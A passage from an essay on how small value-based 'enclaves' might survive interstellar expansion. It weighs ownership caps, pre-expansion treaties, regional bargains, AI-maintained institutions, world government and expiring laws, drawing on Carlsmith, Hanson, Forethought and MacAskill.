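Such a cap would also make conquest harder. With the smaller of the two defensive advantages estimated earlier, rivals would need about 56,000 stars to overwhelm an enclave. If nobody could own more than 1,000, at least 56 owners would have to join the attack. But the enforcer could own far more than 1,000 stars, and Stone worries that it might become corrupt, change its values or cause a disaster itself. The owners could instead agree to act together against anyone who grew too large, but if there were billions of civilisations, some would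 probably combine their resources anyway.

To address exclusion, governments could set rules for unclaimed stars before anyone can reach them. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests deciding in advance how to allocate property, settle disputes and restrict weapons. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) proposes a clause in new laws or treaties that would make claims beyond the solar system depend on international agreement. Other rules might take effect only when a condition is met, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of the Earth's.

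Hardly anyone would object to such a clause today, because the governments involved consider rapid expansion into space extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 30 years. For the same reason, those who agree to it may not take it seriously. A government or company that became able to launch probes would have an enormous incentive to break the rule, and nobody could call the probes back. To be of much use, the agreement would have to include inspections of large launchers before the launchers are ready.

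### A region for each value system

Parties with different values can often both gain by dividing things up instead of fighting. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, deep ecologists want to leave nature alone, while animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering of wild animals. If they fight and each has an even chance of getting everything, each gets 50 points out of 100 on average. If the welfarists instead use the methods that disturb nature least, each side gets 60 for certain.

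An enclave might gain much more from such a bargain than from a fight because it cares most about one place. Suppose its people give their home system 90 points and all other stars together 10, while the rival divides 100 points equally among all stars. An even fight would give each side an expected 50 points. If the enclave instead keeps its home and the rival takes everything else, the enclave gets 90 points and the rival gets almost 100.

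The enclave does not need to be the rival's equal for this to work. By giving up one star, the rival would lose about one part in 100 billion of the galaxy. If the enclave had even a one-in-a-million chance of winning everything, the rival would lose more on average by fighting than by letting it keep its star. But if the enclave could neither win nor do harm, the rival would gain by taking the star whenever conquest used fewer resources than the star was worth. The enclave should therefore bargain while it still has something to offer or withhold.

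Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes partial moral agreement, combined with trade between people who still disagree, as the most likely route to a very good future. The main risk it identifies in such trade is extortion. For example, a neighbour that doesn't care about suffering could threaten to create billions of tortured minds unless the enclave gave up its outer planets. The more the enclave cared about those minds, the more it might concede. Trade may also fail with locusts, which Carlsmith thinks would not give up expansion in exchange for anything.

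The table compares what each safeguard would require of outsiders.

| Safeguard | What outsiders would have to do | Which failures it could block |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing fitness-maximisers | Never create one, anywhere | Potentially all five |
| Taxes and subsidies | Pay for a way of life they may not share | Joining the race |
| Singleton | Obey one authority permanently | Attack, dispossession and exclusion |
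| Permanent alliance | Accept the enclave as a member and let inspectors examine their minds | Attack |
| Mutual guarantees | Defend the enclave, or risk a deposit | Attack |
| Caps on ownership | Stop growing at a fixed size | Attack by a single giant, and some exclusion |
| Rules before expansion | Wait, then share unclaimed stars | Exclusion |
| Regional bargains | Respect a border | Attack, dispossession and exclusion |

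Most of these proposals would do little to stop conversion. Even if a treaty kept foreign armies out of the enclave, the enclave's children might still want to leave.

### Could an arrangement last for millions of years?

Human institutions change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, and partly because written laws never record everything their authors meant. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in 2022 that advanced AI could overcome both problems. An institution could store its values digitally, keep many copies and repair them with error correction. AI officials who never aged could apply those values to new cases. Assadi adds that an official whose goals drifted might be reset to an earlier state. An institution that was also strong enough to defeat any challenger might last for millions of years, or much longer.

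Keeping many copies protects very well against random damage. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of damage between inspections, and the institution follows the majority. With five copies, most would be damaged about once in 100,000 inspections. With 25, this would happen about once in 20 billion billion.

But extra copies, like Drexler's extra cables, don't protect against a flaw they all share. If every copy misunderstands the same law, the majority will confirm the mistake. The institution would also have to stop its officials from reasoning their way to new values. The most extreme solution would be to halt philosophy altogether, but that might be hard to do without also halting technology, since people often have to settle philosophical questions before they can use an invention safely. An enclave protected by an institution that could not learn might become vulnerable to new weapons.

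Holden Karnofsky relied on the idea of stable AI-based societies when he argued that this could be the most important century in history. He later admitted that this part of his case was "pretty hand-wavy", and he discusses the problem in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. Carlsmith is also unsure that such stability is possible. A government would have to foresee internal conflicts and external changes, and control selection among people, organisations and ideas, all at once. Even a small tendency to value power for its own sake could spread, because it would give those who had it an advantage.

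Hanson has a darker worry, that a world government might eventually destroy its own civilisation. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he considered someone whose mood changes every month and who dies in any month when it turns suicidal. To live for 83 years, she needs about a thousand safe months in a row. A civilisation under a world government would have to survive far longer.

One reader estimated a government's chances of survival from the yearly suicide rate for individuals, 13.42 per 100,000. At that rate, a government would have a 98.7% chance of lasting a century, a 26% chance of lasting 10,000 years, and about a one in 10^58 chance of lasting a million years. Another reader replied that the individual rate is a poor guide because governments do not change their minds at random, and elections and other delays give extreme moods time to pass.

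### When the protector is the danger

An AI that could keep a good government in power for a million years could do the same for a terrible one. Caplan, in an excerpt on Econlib (2005), observes that the worst totalitarian regimes did not last long. Killing in the Soviet Union fell sharply after Stalin died, China moved towards a market economy after Mao's death, and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years. Caplan asks whether this was inevitable or just lucky. The deaths of leaders helped to change the first two regimes and foreign armies destroyed the third, but a singleton whose rulers never aged would face neither threat.

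People living under a bad world government would also have nowhere to go. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, argues that people can "vote with their feet" against a bad national government by moving abroad. An independent enclave would keep that option open if it admitted migrants and the singleton let them leave, but a tyrant would have good reason to shut the enclave down.

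Hanson expects the first attempt at world government to end badly. He argues on Overcoming Bias that governments tend to overreach as they grow, and that a world government would inspire less loyalty than nations do because it would have no outside enemies to unite people against. He would rather we improve how we govern before trying it.

But better government might also be dangerous. Hanson has long supported futarchy, a system in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets help select the policies most likely to achieve them. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, he admits overlooking how badly this could go. A world futarchy with the goals of preserving itself and keeping its residents happy might be very good at stopping rivals from emerging, while its culture drifted and its population shrank comfortably towards extinction.

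Even kind and competent founders might have mistaken values. If a European empire of 1700 could have made its laws permanent, it might have preserved slavery forever. The philosopher William MacAskill argues that we know almost nothing about what the best futures would look like and that committing to one vision now would be a great mistake. In *Better Futures* (2025), he would rather aim for "viatopia", a state in which society can still guide itself towards a near-best future. Such a state would plausibly have a very low risk of catastrophe and allow many moral views to flourish. A galaxy with room for enclaves would fit that description better than one with a single way of life.

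To guard against permanent mistakes, Forethought proposes that new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements, which made other countries more willing to join the United States in the project. Its members started negotiating permanent terms after five years, and those terms took effect four years later.

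Temporary rules would help an enclave less than they help humanity as a whole, because it needs protection that its neighbours can't withdraw. If a guarantee had a 95% chance of being renewed every 19 years, it would probably lapse within about 270 years. Renewal would also be slow between stars, since asking settlers 50 light years away for their consent and hearing back would take a century. Temporary rules therefore suit the period before expansion, while everyone can still meet and change their minds.

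Carlsmith thinks we face a choice between too much competition and too much control, both of which are frightening. Limits on reproduction, technology and settlement might restrain competition, but they could also produce tyranny or a stagnant monopoly that keeps everyone else out. He points out that people who call for more control usually imagine the version they would like best, which may not be the one they get. He still concludes that the best futures would need a good deal of control, at least over locust-like values.

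A questioner at Carlsmith's talk suggested allowing every way of life except that of the locusts. Carlsmith replied that this would help if locusts were the only threat, but other values might also have a competitive advantage, and people might want to forbid sadists for different reasons.

How much control is worthwhile depends on how much damage locusts would do. The commenter who thought defence dominance 80% likely estimated that letting locusts loose would reduce the future's expected value by about 20%, and favoured safeguards wherever it was unclear that defence had the advantage. On that estimate, a singleton that removed the threat would be worth having only if its own expected damage was below 20%. An enclave that wanted just one well-defended star might set the limit lower, because a hostile singleton would be more dangerous to it than quarrelling locusts.
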